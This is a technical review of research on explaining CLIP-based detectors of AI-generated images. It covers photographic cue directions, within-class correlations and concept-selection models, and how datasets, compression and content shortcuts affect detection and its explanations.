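Each of the 168 qualities is a cue, a direction in CLIP's shared space that runs from one description to its opposite. ChatGPT supplied a long list of candidates, following instructions to name photographic and perceptual qualities and avoid objects. One example runs from oversaturation to balanced saturation, and another from heavy to subtle vignetting (darkening towards the corners). If t₊ and t₋ are the text vectors of the two prompts, both scaled to length 1, the cue is

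a = (t₊ − t₋) / |t₊ − t₋|

and an image with feature v has the cue score s = a·v. A higher score means that the image is closer to the first description relative to the second.

The subtraction removes whatever the two prompts have in common, including the large component that all text vectors share.

A cue's name may not accurately describe what it measures. One cue has the poles "no glitch artifacts" and "glitch artifacts". If the prompts are worded like that, they differ only in the word "no", and the cue depends on how CLIP represents negation. A "documentary look" could also include typical documentary subjects, such as crowds and streets, even though the list was meant to exclude content.

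The two prompts can also describe forgery itself. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Willi and colleagues tried ten such pairs, including "A real photograph" and "An AI-generated image", and classified each image by which prompt was closer. The only training was choosing the best pair. On the ProGAN images, the pair chosen for that dataset reached an AP of 0.99, which is hard to reconcile with Tan and colleagues' view that CLIP has no notion of real and fake. But it may have worked because ProGAN's images are visibly wrong. On SynthCLIC, the best pair reached only 0.66.

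### Correlation within each class

Willi and colleagues correlate each cue score with the detector's logit among images of the same class. Correlating them across all images would be misleading. A working detector gives the two classes different logits, so any cue that differs between the classes would correlate with the logit, even if the detector didn't use it.

Suppose that forged images have an average logit of 2 and real ones −2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. Suppose also that forged images are one standard deviation more saturated on average, but that saturation and the logit are uncorrelated within each class. With equal numbers of real and forged images, the correlation between saturation and the logit over the whole set would be 0.40.

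These were some of the stronger associations for the detector trained on SynthCLIC:

| Photographic quality | Forgery score tends to be | Strength of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean framing | Higher | 0.333 |
| Clean low-light rendering | Higher | 0.306 |
| Instant-film texture | Lower | 0.302 |
| Documentary look | Lower | 0.216 |

The associations are modest. Clean framing accounts for about 11% of the variation in the logit within a class, and documentary look for about 5%. These figures are squared correlations, which give the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. They can't be added because the cues overlap. For example, a grainy instant photograph probably also looks more like documentary work.

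The pattern is still relevant to false alarms, because it doesn't depend on the difference between real and forged images. It suggests that a carefully composed, noise-free photograph is more likely than a snapshot to be mistaken for a forgery, and that a forged image with the texture of instant film is more likely to pass as real. A newsroom would therefore have some reason to be cautious about a high score on a polished press photograph.

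Even a strong correlation within a class doesn't show that the detector uses the cue. For a detector with weights w on the image feature v, the covariance between a cue score and the logit is

Cov(a·v, w·v) = aᵀΣw

where Σ is the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of v. This can be large even when a·w is zero, meaning that a change along the cue alone would leave the logit unchanged. If cleanly framed pictures also tend to have little noise, a detector that responds only to noise will give them higher scores, and framing will correlate with the logit. To find out whether the detector uses framing, one would have to change the framing and nothing else.

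### Shifts between a photograph and its counterparts

Willi and colleagues also use SynthCLIC to measure how the forged images differ from the real ones. For each cue, they compute a paired shift, which is the cue score of a forged image minus that of the photograph it was based on. Both images show roughly the same scene, so most of the effect of the subject cancels out.

A paired shift describes the dataset and doesn't depend on the detector, so it can differ from the within-class correlation. If the generators made every scene more saturated, the shift for saturation would be large, even if more saturated images within a class scored no higher than others. A cue could also correlate with the logit within each class without differing between the two images of a pair.

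In one example from the February version, the photograph has lower contrast, less saturation and less detail than its four generated counterparts, and it has some noise and grain. The generated images look more professional, with sharp details and a shallow depth of field. Willi and colleagues also applied CLIP-IQA, an existing method that rates images by comparing them with opposite descriptions. The ratings of real and forged images had only limited overlap for some attributes, such as quality, beauty, noisiness and sharpness.

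In both these differences and the within-class correlations, cleaner images fall on the forged side. The two findings aren't fully independent, because CLIP supplies the CLIP-IQA ratings, the cue scores and the detector's features. If CLIP's features didn't distinguish a smooth sky from a lack of sensor noise, all three would contain the same mistake. Measuring noise directly from the pixels would be a better test of whether the generated images are less noisy.

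### How much the named cues can predict

Willi and colleagues then measured how well the 168 cues separate real from forged images when a classifier has nothing else to go on. They compared three linear classifiers, each with a more restricted input than the one before:

| Input to the classifier | Numbers per image | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's full feature h | 1,024 | 0.921 | 7.9 |
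| The vector v in the shared space | 768 | 0.893 | 10.7 |
| The named cue scores | 168 | 0.834 | 16.6 |

The last column, derived from the definition of AUROC, is the share of pairs of one real and one forged image in which the real image scores higher.

The classifiers are nested because each cue score is a weighted sum of the coordinates of v, and v, apart from its scaling, is a linear function of h. A classifier that multiplies the cue scores by weights βₖ computes

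Σₖ βₖ(aₖ·v) = (Σₖ βₖaₖ)·v

so it is also a linear classifier on v, with weights restricted to combinations of the 168 cues. Each step can therefore only remove options.

Projecting h into the shared space, so that it can be compared with text, lowers AUROC by 0.028. Restricting v to the named cues lowers it by another 0.059. The cue classifier misranks roughly twice as many pairs as the classifier that uses the full feature, but it keeps about four-fifths of the full feature's advantage over chance.

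The result shows that the named cues contain enough information to predict much of the difference between real and forged images in SynthCLIC. It doesn't show that photographic qualities account for four-fifths of what the detector does, because the cue classifier is a new model trained on the same labels and may reach similar results in a different way. If framing and noise are correlated in the data, a classifier that only has framing scores will do well even if the original detector responds only to noise.

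The meanings of the named cues may not fully account for the AUROC of 0.834. Almost any 168 directions in a 768-dimensional space would preserve some of the evidence, so the score is most informative when compared with the AUROC for 168 random directions, or for 168 cues about an irrelevant subject such as food.

Willi and colleagues adopted this cautious reading only in their August revision. In February 2026, they had written that CLIP detectors rely mainly on high-level photographic attributes.

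### Stable profiles and unstable axes

A detector's cue profile is the list of its correlations with all 168 cues. When Willi and colleagues refitted the linear detector, the profiles correlated at 0.991, so the associations with framing and film texture weren't an accident of one training run. High agreement is expected because a linear detector's loss has no separate local minima where different runs could get stuck. The result is still useful, since several other ways of explaining the same detector fail this test.

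One of these is the eight-component version of the detector, the factorised head. It reduces h to eight numbers with a matrix W₁ and combines them into a logit with a second matrix W₂:

logit = hW₁W₂

A penalty during training keeps the eight numbers roughly uncorrelated, in the hope that each will stand for a different quality. In the February version, Willi and colleagues described individual axes by the cues and phrases nearest to them. The most important axis for SynthCLIC was closest to phrases about minimalism, such as "Minimalist white backdrop".

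Between refits, however, the cue profiles of single axes correlated at only 0.119. Multiplying by a rotation matrix R explains why. If we replace W₁ with W₁R and W₂ with RᵀW₂, the logit becomes

hW₁RRᵀW₂ = hW₁W₂

because RRᵀ is the identity matrix. Every image keeps its score, but all eight axes have changed. The penalty doesn't prevent this, since its value also stays the same under a rotation. Training therefore has no reason to prefer one set of axes to another, and the random starting point largely determines which set it reaches.

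All the runs in the February version used the same random seed, which made the problem harder to see. The axes looked similar even across detectors trained on different datasets, and Willi and colleagues suspected that the shared seed was the cause. The choice of axes did not affect detection performance. AP on SynthCLIC was 0.92 with the penalty on the eight numbers, with a different penalty on the weights, and with no penalty.

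### Selecting a few concepts for each image

A profile of 168 correlations is a lot to read, and it describes a whole dataset. Someone who wants to know why a particular picture got a high score would rather have a few words about that picture. Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*, designed a classifier that selects a small set of concepts for each image, and Willi and colleagues adapted it to forgery detection. Its logit is

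logit = Σₖ zₖsₖβₖ

where sₖ is the image's similarity to concept k, βₖ is a learned weight, and zₖ is a gate that is either 1 or 0. A gate of 0 removes the concept from the sum for that image. The probability that gate k is open is

P(zₖ = 1) = 1/(1 + e^(−gₖ·v))

where gₖ is another learned vector. A penalty pulls these probabilities towards a very small value, 1 in 10,000 in both studies, so that a gate opens only if it helps the classification enough.

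On ImageNet photographs, Panousis and colleagues started with 4,505 concepts, and the model used about 7% of them for an average image. Its accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 77.9% when all the concepts were always active. For forgery detection, Willi and colleagues tried the 168 cues and a larger set of phrases from the TextSpan work on attention heads. On CNNSpot, their name for the ProGAN training images and the accompanying, mostly GAN-made test images, both versions matched the ordinary detector's AP of 0.96. On SynthCLIC, AP was 0.85 with the cues and 0.88 with the phrases, compared with 0.92 for the ordinary detector.

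The selected concepts often seem plausible. For CNNSpot, moiré patterns and tiling artifacts indicated forgery, which fits the repeating traces that GANs leave. For SynthCLIC, the indicators included ringing artifacts and catchlights (reflections of a light source in the eyes). But when Willi and colleagues retrained the model with a different random seed, the lists of selected concepts overlapped by only about 0.24, where 1 means identical lists.

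Overlapping cues make this instability likely. If two cues have nearly the same score for every image, the model can use either, and the penalty favours using only one. Small differences in training then determine which cue appears in the explanation. The within-class correlations don't have this problem, because they are calculated separately for each cue, so both cues would appear.

The gates are a further difficulty because they depend on the whole vector v, which contains far more than the named concepts. A gate labelled "print texture" could learn to open whenever v contains some unnamed trace of a camera. The model would then add a contribution labelled "print texture" even if the image has none. Much of the evidence may therefore come from zₖ, although the concept's name describes sₖ.

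Some results fit this explanation. In a test with 200 bird species and an older version of CLIP, Panousis and colleagues found that adding the gates raised accuracy from 64.7% to 72.3%, although the model then used only about a fifth of its concepts per image. Using fewer concepts would be unlikely to produce such a large gain by itself, but gates that bring in additional information from v could easily do so. On SynthCLIC, the gates for "glitch artifacts" and "print texture" opened for about a tenth of the real photographs and almost none of the forged images, so an open gate was evidence that an image was real, whatever the similarity score.

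Panousis and colleagues also point out that the model can't compensate when CLIP misses a concept that is present in an image, because a concept to which CLIP assigns zero similarity contributes nothing.

### A different dataset, a different profile

The cue profiles from SynthCLIC and CNNSpot correlate at 0.008, so knowing which qualities go with forgery scores in one dataset is essentially no help in predicting them in the other. A linear detector trained on SynthCLIC also transferred poorly, with an AP of 0.92 on SynthCLIC but 0.42 on CNNSpot, where random scores would give about 0.5.

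The February version contains the full comparison, with slightly different figures because Willi and colleagues later retrained the detectors under a simpler procedure:

| Tested on | Trained on CNNSpot | Trained on SynthBuster+ | Trained on SynthCLIC | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| SynthBuster+ | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| SynthCLIC | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

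These results are much less encouraging than those of Cozzolino and colleagues, whose detector did well on unfamiliar generators after training on only a handful of images.

Unfamiliar generators can't fully explain the drop in performance. All four generators in SynthCLIC also appear in SynthBuster+, yet the performance of a detector trained on SynthBuster+ fell from 0.99 to 0.64 when tested on SynthCLIC. The photographs and descriptions differed between the two datasets, and this was enough to cause a large drop.

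An AP of 0.38 also means the ranking was partly reversed. With equal numbers of real and forged images, the lowest possible AP is about 1 − ln 2, or 0.31, which occurs when every real image ranks above every forged one. The February detector trained on SynthCLIC had an AP of 0.32 on ProGAN images and 0.31 on CycleGAN images, so its rankings were almost completely reversed. Its accuracy on both was 17%, so swapping its two answers would have raised it to 83%.

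Differences in photographic quality may explain why a detector trained on one dataset can fail on another. Willi and colleagues looked at the images with extreme values on each dataset's main axis. In CNNSpot, the images at the forged end had obvious artifacts, and those at the real end were clear and sharp. In SynthCLIC, the images at the forged end were highly saturated, while the real photographs at the other end looked unprofessional, with low contrast and sensor noise. A detector that had learned to associate clean images with forgery would therefore misclassify ProGAN's images. Detectors also failed in the opposite direction. The one trained on CNNSpot had an AP of only 0.37 on SynthBuster+'s images from Imagen 3 and Flux Dev, so it ranked most of them below the photographs.

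This account of the reversal is plausible but incomplete. If every cue had reversed, the two profiles would have a strong negative correlation, but their correlation is near zero. A few influential cues may have reversed while the rest were unrelated, or the detector may respond to something the cues don't describe.

### A detector trained on thousands of generators

Training one detector on all three datasets helped, but it didn't fully match separate detectors for each. *Community Forensics* (Park and Owens, 2024) went much further, collecting 2.7 million forged images from 4,803 generators, most of them Stable Diffusion variants that hobbyists had shared online. It added the same number of real images and retrained a small CLIP-style image encoder along with its classifier.

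Their best detector had a mean AP of 0.987 and an accuracy of 89.2% on images from 21 generators, including Imagen 3 and Flux, that were absent from the training data. UniFD, trained only on ProGAN, had a mean AP of 0.592 and an accuracy of 54.0% on the same images. An ordinary image network without CLIP, trained on GenImage's eight generators, had a mean AP of 0.912. For new generators, the range of the training data evidently mattered more than CLIP's features.

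Park and Owens varied the number of generators in a detector's training data from 3 to 3,333 while keeping the total at 100,000 images. Performance rose steadily and began to level off at about 1,000 generators. It improved even on GANs, although all the training generators were latent diffusion models. In another experiment, it made little difference to detection whether the captions used to make the forged images matched the real photographs. Pairing real and forged images in this way may therefore matter more for explaining a detector than for training one on very large datasets.

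They also found that freezing the encoder consistently made detection worse, the opposite of Ojha and colleagues' result with a single training generator. But retraining the encoder makes the detector harder to describe in words, because nothing in this training keeps the encoder's features aligned with CLIP's text vectors. The words closest to the new classifier's weights would no longer mean much. Within-class correlations would still be possible, because they need only the detector's logits and cue scores, which can come from an unmodified CLIP.

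## Do detectors use evidence that captions cannot describe?

Detectors built on CLIP almost certainly use some evidence that an ordinary caption leaves out. When researchers remove the part of CLIP's features that matches a caption of the image, detection stays accurate and often improves. But the subject of a picture still affects these detectors, and researchers disagree about whether that helps or harms them.

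If Tan and colleagues are right about concept matching, detectors use semantic content as evidence. The correlations with clean framing and film texture suggest that they use photographic style instead. Other researchers think that good detectors respond mainly to traces of the generating process that have no everyday names. A caption decoder could describe content, and perhaps style if its training captions mention it, but not these traces.

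### Faces that stay grouped by person

Shuai, Fan and colleagues argue in *When Detectors Forget Forensics* that a CLIP detector falls back on content when the traces of forgery are faint or unfamiliar. They call this semantic fallback. To look for it, they retrained CLIP's image encoder to detect forgeries in FaceForensics++, a collection of real and manipulated face videos, and measured how strongly its features still grouped images by person. Their measure, the identity similarity gap, is

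ΔS = S_same − S_different

where S_same is the average cosine similarity between images of the same person and S_different is the average between images of different people. A detector that ignored identity would have a gap near zero. These are the values for CLIP's final layer:

| Face videos | ΔS before retraining | ΔS after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ (used for training) | 0.333 | 0.317 |
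| Celeb-DF v2 | 0.385 | 0.398 |
| DFDC | 0.392 | 0.413 |

Retraining barely changed the grouping, which became slightly weaker on the familiar videos and slightly stronger on the two unfamiliar collections. The grouping's persistence is more convincing than these changes, which are small and come without any estimate of how much they would vary between training runs. The gap may also reflect more than identity, because images of one person often come from the same video and so can share a background, lighting and compression.

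Shuai and colleagues then averaged frozen CLIP's features for each person in the training set and found the main directions in which these averages differ. For each test image, they computed the share of the feature's squared length that lies along these directions. In all three collections, this share was higher on average for images the detector got wrong.

That fits semantic fallback, but it doesn't show that identity caused the mistakes. If a forged image has only a faint trace of forgery, identity makes up a larger share of its feature even when the identity component is its usual size. The detector could then miss the forgery just because the trace is faint.

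### Weakening the identity directions

An intervention is a better test. If the columns of a matrix U are the identity directions, each perpendicular to the others and of length 1, then

f_λ = f − λUUᵀf

shrinks the part of a feature f that lies along them. With λ = 0 nothing changes, and with λ = 1 that part disappears. Shuai and colleagues trained a linear classifier on FaceForensics++ features from frozen CLIP after shrinking them in this way. On Celeb-DF its score rose from 66.4 without shrinking to 67.8 at λ = 0.8, and on DFDC from 65.7 to 67.0 at λ = 0.2. The gains are small and irregular. At λ = 0.6, DFDC gained only 0.1. Shrinking the same number of random directions would have been a useful comparison, but they don't report one.

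The experiment also removed no information, because λ never exceeded 0.8. A linear classifier can undo the shrinking with weights that are 1/(1 − λ) times as large along the identity directions, or five times as large at λ = 0.8. Shrinking does make those directions harder to use in a short training run such as this one, which made two passes through the data. The small gains therefore suggest that the classifier transfers better when it relies less on identity.

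Their full detector provides stronger evidence. It runs a frozen copy of CLIP alongside the one being trained, finds the main directions among the frozen copy's features for small image patches, and subtracts part of the trained features along those directions in the last four layers. It adjusts the amount subtracted for each image and layer. On five sets of face videos, this raised average AUROC from 0.888 to 0.944. The same detector reached 97.3% on the 19 sets used for UniFD and 93.8% on GenImage.

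It is less clear that the detector improved because it lost content. Subtracting a single direction worked almost as well as subtracting 64, with average AUROCs of 0.914 and 0.917 in a separate comparison. The formula for finding the directions doesn't first subtract the average patch feature. If patch features share a large common component, as CLIP's image vectors do, the leading direction will lie close to that average. Subtracting it would then mostly remove what all patches have in common, which carries little information about who or what is in the picture.

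Shuai and colleagues accept that content and forgery evidence overlap. In their simplified model, the error on unfamiliar images depends on λ as (1 − λ)²A + λ²B, where A is the harm from keeping content and B is the harm from losing useful evidence along with it. The best λ is A/(A + B), which is below 1 whenever B is above zero. The formula is an assumption, but it fits their admission that the detector can't separate harmful content from useful content.

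If a detector does rely on identity, a caption would reveal little about it. ClipCap's training captions use terms like "a woman" or "a politician", so two people with very different features could get the same caption. A list of nearest words might reveal more because it can include names, as the StarGAN list did with celebrities.

### Removing what a caption expresses

The detector in *NS-Net* relates more directly to captions because it removes the directions that captions occupy. The idea came from comparing 1,000 real photographs with 1,000 images from SDXL, a diffusion model. In a t-SNE plot, the CLIP features of the real and forged images mixed together when SDXL was given captions of the photographs, but formed clear clusters when it was given unrelated prompts.

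*NS-Net* infers from this that content hinders detection. A simpler explanation is that the unrelated prompts gave the forged images different subjects, so content alone could separate the groups. A detector tested on such images might appear to recognise forgery when it has only learned which subjects the forged images show.

*NS-Net* removes content with the null-space projection described earlier, using a caption that the BLIP model generates for each image. The paper trains on batches of 32 images, so the projection removes at most 32 of 768 dimensions.

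The projection removes much of the content, but not all of it. CLIP can classify ImageNet photographs without further training by comparing them with the names of 1,000 categories. Projection cut its accuracy from 72.04% to 15.36%, still about 150 times chance. Removing text directions should harm accuracy most on a test like this, which compares images with names, so a classifier trained on the projected features might recognise many more objects.

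Detection improved nevertheless. The researchers tried three captioning models, including the one Tan and colleagues used as a decoder, and measured mean accuracy on two benchmarks:

| Benchmark | No projection (%) | With ClipCap's captions (%) | With Qwen-7B's captions (%) | With BLIP's captions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGCDetectBench | 87.5 | 91.2 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| AIGIBench | 80.4 | 82.7 | 85.7 | 87.0 |

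The ClipCap result is the best evidence that a detector can work without the information a caption describes. A detector trained without the direction of each image's ClipCap caption did better than one that kept it, so most of its evidence must lie elsewhere in the feature.

Text other than the caption might still describe that evidence, because a ClipCap caption leaves out much of what is visible and rarely mentions style. Training also adjusts the image encoder with LoRA, so the encoder could move some content into directions that remain after the projection.

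Some of the improvement may come from the threshold. Adding the projection to UniFD raised its mean accuracy on eight diffusion models from 66.8% to 80.7%, but these figures cover only forged images. A detector that called more images forged would also have improved on this measure, while misclassifying more real photographs. The AIGCDetectBench mean has a similar weakness because it averages one figure for real images with 17 for forged ones.

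### Detectors that keep the content

Yan and colleagues take the opposite view and try to preserve what CLIP has learned about content. They reason that generators imitate real images, so a detector that already recognises dogs only has to tell real dogs from forged ones. This is easier than separating all real images from all forged ones.

Their method, called Effort, splits weight matrices in CLIP's attention layers into a sum of simple terms:

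W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σₙuₙvₙᵀ

Each term reads from one direction, vₖ, and writes to another, uₖ, and the terms are ordered from the largest σ to the smallest. Effort freezes the large terms, which Yan and colleagues believe hold CLIP's general knowledge, and trains only the small ones. Penalties during training keep the new directions perpendicular to the frozen ones.

This design is meant to prevent a detector from memorising its training forgeries. An ordinary image network trained on FaceForensics++ fitted the forged images after only a few iterations, with a loss about 100 times smaller than for the real ones. Its features varied along only two main directions, which left little room to represent anything else.

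*NS-Net* compares its detector, which removes content, with Effort, which preserves it. Both were trained on the same ProGAN and Stable Diffusion images. On AIGCDetectBench, NS-Net had higher mean accuracy (93.2% vs. 87.8%), but Effort had higher average precision (0.997 vs. 0.992). Both rank forged images above real ones almost perfectly, so the difference in accuracy mostly reflects where their thresholds fall. The benchmark therefore can't show whether keeping content harms detection.

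The two approaches are also more compatible than they sound, because Effort protects the weights with which CLIP processes an image, while NS-Net removes directions from the features that CLIP outputs. A detector could use what it has learned about dogs to find what is wrong with the fur in a forged picture, then remove the information that the picture shows a dog. A caption decoded from Effort's features would probably still mention a dog, whether the picture was real or forged.

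Wang and colleagues found that the difference between real and forged images varies with the subject, so their Semantic Discrepancy-aware Detector takes content into account. It stores CLIP features for small patches of real photographs and uses them to reconstruct the features of each new image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of real images only, so errors should be larger for forged ones. A second network combines these errors with fine visual detail. The researchers avoid text because they consider prompts too coarse to capture what an image looks like.

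This detector reached 93.61% accuracy on the 19 sets, with an average precision of 0.985. Reconstruction alone reached 81.64% accuracy, about the same as UniFD, but its average precision was already 0.974. Here too, the later additions improved the threshold more than the ranking.

The same paper contains some of the better evidence that detectors use traces that have no name. On images from 13 newer generators, its detector had an average AUROC of 0.951, compared with 0.623 for UniFD and 0.903 for NPR, a detector that looks only at relations between neighbouring pixels and doesn't use CLIP. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer generators get the overall content right but still make pixel-level errors. Everyday language has no words for most relations between neighbouring pixels, and captions never describe them.

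### Human and AI paintings in CLIP's space

CLIP's features can separate human from AI-made pictures without a trained detector. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Andrea Asperti combined 1,474 AI-generated paintings with paintings from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, largely separated the two groups along the first two directions without using the labels.

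Asperti altered the pictures to find out what the separation depends on. Converting them to greyscale made the groups overlap only slightly more. Shrinking them to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarging them again left most of the separation intact, but at 24 by 24 pixels it had largely gone. Asperti also trained a classifier on the features of random crops:

| Width of crop, as a share of the picture's shorter side | Accuracy |
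|---|---|
| 10% | 0.516 |
| 20% | 0.763 |
| 40% | 0.943 |

Asperti concludes that the difference lies in patterns of intermediate size, larger than fine texture but smaller than the composition. However, a difference in content could produce the same results. The AI paintings came from just 73 prompts, so their subjects and styles may well differ from those in a museum's collection. A portrait is still recognisable in greyscale or at 112 pixels, and a crop of 40% may contain most of a face, but a crop of 10% might show only a piece of cloth.

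The next experiments used measurements that don't depend on naming a painting's subject. The AI paintings had more contrast. The standard deviation of brightness within each picture averaged 22.6 for the AI paintings and 17.2 for the human ones. A caption could mention high contrast, but contrast accounted for only a small part of the separation between the two groups.

A scattering transform did better. It applies filters that respond to light and dark patterns of a given size and orientation, and records the strength of each response. It then filters the map of responses again to capture how patterns of different sizes occur together. The AI paintings had stronger responses at every size, and the biggest differences were in the combinations of sizes. Using up to 1,009 of these measurements, a linear model explained 41% of the variation along the first direction and 49% along the second,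 and a small neural network explained about 60% of each.

Asperti also tested whether changing the scattering measurements would move a picture in CLIP's space, rather than treating successful prediction as an explanation. Small changes designed to alter the scattering prediction moved the AI paintings by about 0.02 on average along the first direction, compared with 0.079 for changes designed using CLIP itself. So the scattering measurements capture part of what CLIP responds to, but leave much of it unexplained.

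Some of the changes designed with CLIP were nearly invisible. In four examples, no pixel value changed by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The pictures still moved by 0.21 to 0.47 in the plane of the first two directions. One moved from 0.03 to 0.43 along the first direction. These examples moved much further than the average of 0.079, so they may not be typical.

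Asperti takes this as evidence that CLIP relies on information people can hardly see. The experiment shows that CLIP's features can change greatly without a difference a viewer could describe. But neural networks are generally vulnerable to small changes designed to mislead them, and a similar change might push a picture just as far along a direction that separates portraits from landscapes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the natural difference between human and AI paintings is invisible. Pushing pictures along several directions with obvious meanings, under the same limit, would provide a baseline.

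A caption decoder would have trouble with either possibility. An invisible change could alter the caption, and readers would be unable to see the difference in the painting. If the detector used the scattering patterns themselves, the decoder could not describe them, because no ordinary caption says how strongly patterns 8 and 32 pixels wide occur together.

### Compression and image size

Some traces, mainly those of compression, can be named but are missing from captions because people don't mention them when describing a picture. Asperti tried to rule out compression by saving every painting again as a PNG file, and CLIP's features didn't change. But PNG stores pixels exactly, so any marks left by earlier JPEG compression would remain. The shrinking test is more reassuring because it destroys much of the fine detail in which such marks appear.

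Grommelt and colleagues compared six common datasets and found that in all of them the real images were JPEG-compressed, while the forged ones were uncompressed PNG files. In four of the six, the real images also came in many sizes and the forged ones in only a few. The six datasets include UniFD's training images and the diffusion images that Ojha and colleagues added for testing, so compression could have contributed to UniFD's results. Randomly compressing images during training, as the CNN-Spot researchers did, makes compression less useful as a shortcut but doesn't correct an imbalance in the test images.

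When Grommelt and colleagues compressed forged images from GenImage, their detectors called many more of them real. This could have happened because compression destroyed the generator's traces, so the researchers repeated the test on real photographs, which contain no such traces and had never been compressed. A detector trained on Midjourney images labelled 80.45% of these photographs correctly before compression, 94.84% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. The detector had evidently learned to treat compression as a sign that an image is real.

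Similarly, they found that detectors made more mistakes on real photographs that were close in size to the forged training images. A network that needs a fixed input size has to shrink a large photograph more than a small forged image, and shrinking leaves traces. These detectors didn't use CLIP, but CLIP also takes images of a fixed size, so its features could record the same difference.

Equalising compression and size in the training data removed a shortcut that had limited the detectors' performance. It made them more robust to compression and improved their results on unfamiliar generators by more than 11 percentage points. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) uses another check, reporting results separately for compressed and uncompressed real images. The difference did not affect its own detector, but some competing methods were less consistent.

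Unlike a difference in compression, a difference in image dimensions might show up indirectly in a decoded caption, as "a blurry photo" or "a close-up", but few readers would guess the cause.

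## How can a detector built without CLIP be described in words?

There are two main ways to put such a detector's features into words. One is to fit a linear map from them to CLIP's space, where the methods described so far apply. The other is to train a network that turns them directly into input for a language model. Both have worked to some extent on ordinary image classifiers. Nobody seems to have published either for a forgery detector, and the linear map could easily lose the evidence the detector relies on.

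Many good detectors would need this kind of translation. CNN-Spot and NPR don't use CLIP, and Park and Owens retrained their encoder without keeping it aligned with CLIP's text vectors. *Metric-Aligned Group Relative Policy Optimization for Explainable Deepfake Detection* (2026) lists frozen features from DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 among the features that work well for detection. SigLIP 2 has its own text encoder, so one could compare its features with words directly, but DINOv3 learned from images alone.

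### Fitting an aligner

An aligner is a learned linear map from another network's feature f(x) to the vector CLIP(x) that CLIP produces for the same image. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, choose a matrix W and a vector b to minimise the average of

‖W f(x) + b − CLIP(x)‖²

over many images. This is ordinary linear regression, with a separate regression for each coordinate of CLIP's vector. It needs no captions or labels, and neither network changes. Moayeri and colleagues used ImageNet photographs, and about a fifth of the training set was enough. They kept the map linear because a more flexible one might change the meaning of the features.

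They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the target vectors that the map predicts. R² was above 0.6 for many pairs of networks. That is surprisingly high for networks with different designs and training, but it can still leave more than a third of the variation unexplained.

After alignment, we can compare the network's features with text as if they came from CLIP. Networks trained on ImageNet without labels reached 85% accuracy this way on a task with 17 broad categories. Most networks were barely better than chance at recognising digits, probably because training on ImageNet rarely requires telling them apart. Most also beat CLIP at naming colours, although that test had only eleven images, each a patch of a single colour.

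### Decoding a classifier's weights

Moayeri and colleagues also turned vectors into text. An ImageNet classifier ends in a linear layer with one weight vector for each of its 1,000 classes. They rescaled each weight vector to match the spread of ordinary image features, passed it through the aligner and decoded it into a single word. The decoder, *ZeroCap* (2021), needs no extra training. It steers GPT-2 towards text whose CLIP vector is close to the given one. Here, the text started with the words "Image of a".

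For a ResNet-50, this produced "lizard" for the American alligator class and "clock" for the hourglass class. Paid workers then saw each word with a collage of images from its class and chose one of four answers. The reported success rate of over 92% counts every answer except "unrelated":

| Classifier | Main object (%) | Main or similar object (%) | Anything but "unrelated" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
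| Swin (a transformer) | 69.51 | 84.60 | 94.48 |
| ResNet-50 | 71.36 | 88.37 | 95.14 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 60.47 | 76.45 | 92.18 |

The last column includes words for other things that often appear in the images, such as "freeway" for the water tower class. These words may reveal that a classifier has learned to associate an object with its surroundings.

The ratings themselves are unreliable. Two workers rated each word, and on average they agreed 88.9% of the time about whether it was related to the images. But about 94% of all answers were on the "related" side, so two workers who answered at that rate without reading the word would have agreed 88.6% of the time. In the paper's sample of 45 classes, about ten of the Swin words name no plausible object, including "a" for golf ball, "previously" for pot pie and "member" for T-shirt. Yet only 5.5% of the answers for Swin were "unrelated". Showing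 workers some words with the wrong class would have revealed how lenient they were, but Moayeri and colleagues don't report doing so.

The test also depends on knowing what each vector should mean. A forgery detector has a single weight vector, and its meaning is what we want to find out. If ZeroCap returned "garage", we couldn't use a collage to check whether that was right.

There is also a mathematical problem, because weights don't transform in the same way as features. Let w be a detector's weight vector and z its image feature. To give the same scores in CLIP's space, apart from a constant, we need a vector u such that u·(Wz) = w·z for every z, which means Wᵀu = w. Moayeri and colleagues' method decodes Ww instead. The vectors u and Ww are the same if W is a rotation, but they generally point in different directions, and sometimes no suitable u exists.

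### How an aligner can lose the evidence

In an invented example, a detector's network produces two numbers for each image, (c, n). The number c is 1 for an indoor scene and −1 for an outdoor one, and n is 1 if the pixels contain a generator's noise pattern and −1 if they don't. The detector's weights are (0, 1), so its logit is n, and the detector classifies every image correctly. CLIP's vector is (c, 0), because in this example CLIP doesn't encode the noise.

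| Image | Detector's feature | Logit | CLIP's vector | Aligned feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, indoors | (1, −1) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Forged, indoors | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Real, outdoors | (−1, −1) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Forged, outdoors | (−1, 1) | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

The best aligner keeps c and multiplies n by zero. It fits perfectly but gives the real and forged indoor images the same vector, so any decoder would describe them identically. An aligner can therefore have a high R², which means that the detector's features predict CLIP's vectors well, and still lose the detector's own information.

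The aligner can also produce a false explanation. Suppose the detector has learned to ignore the scene, so that its feature is (0, n), and we fit the aligner on equal numbers of real and forged images, with three-quarters of the forged ones indoors and three-quarters of the real ones outdoors. The best prediction of CLIP's vector is then (0.5n, 0). The aligner therefore maps every forged image to (0.5, 0), which points towards "indoors", even if the image shows a beach. The detector uses only noise, but the explanation describes a scene because noise and scene were correlated in the images used to fit the aligner.

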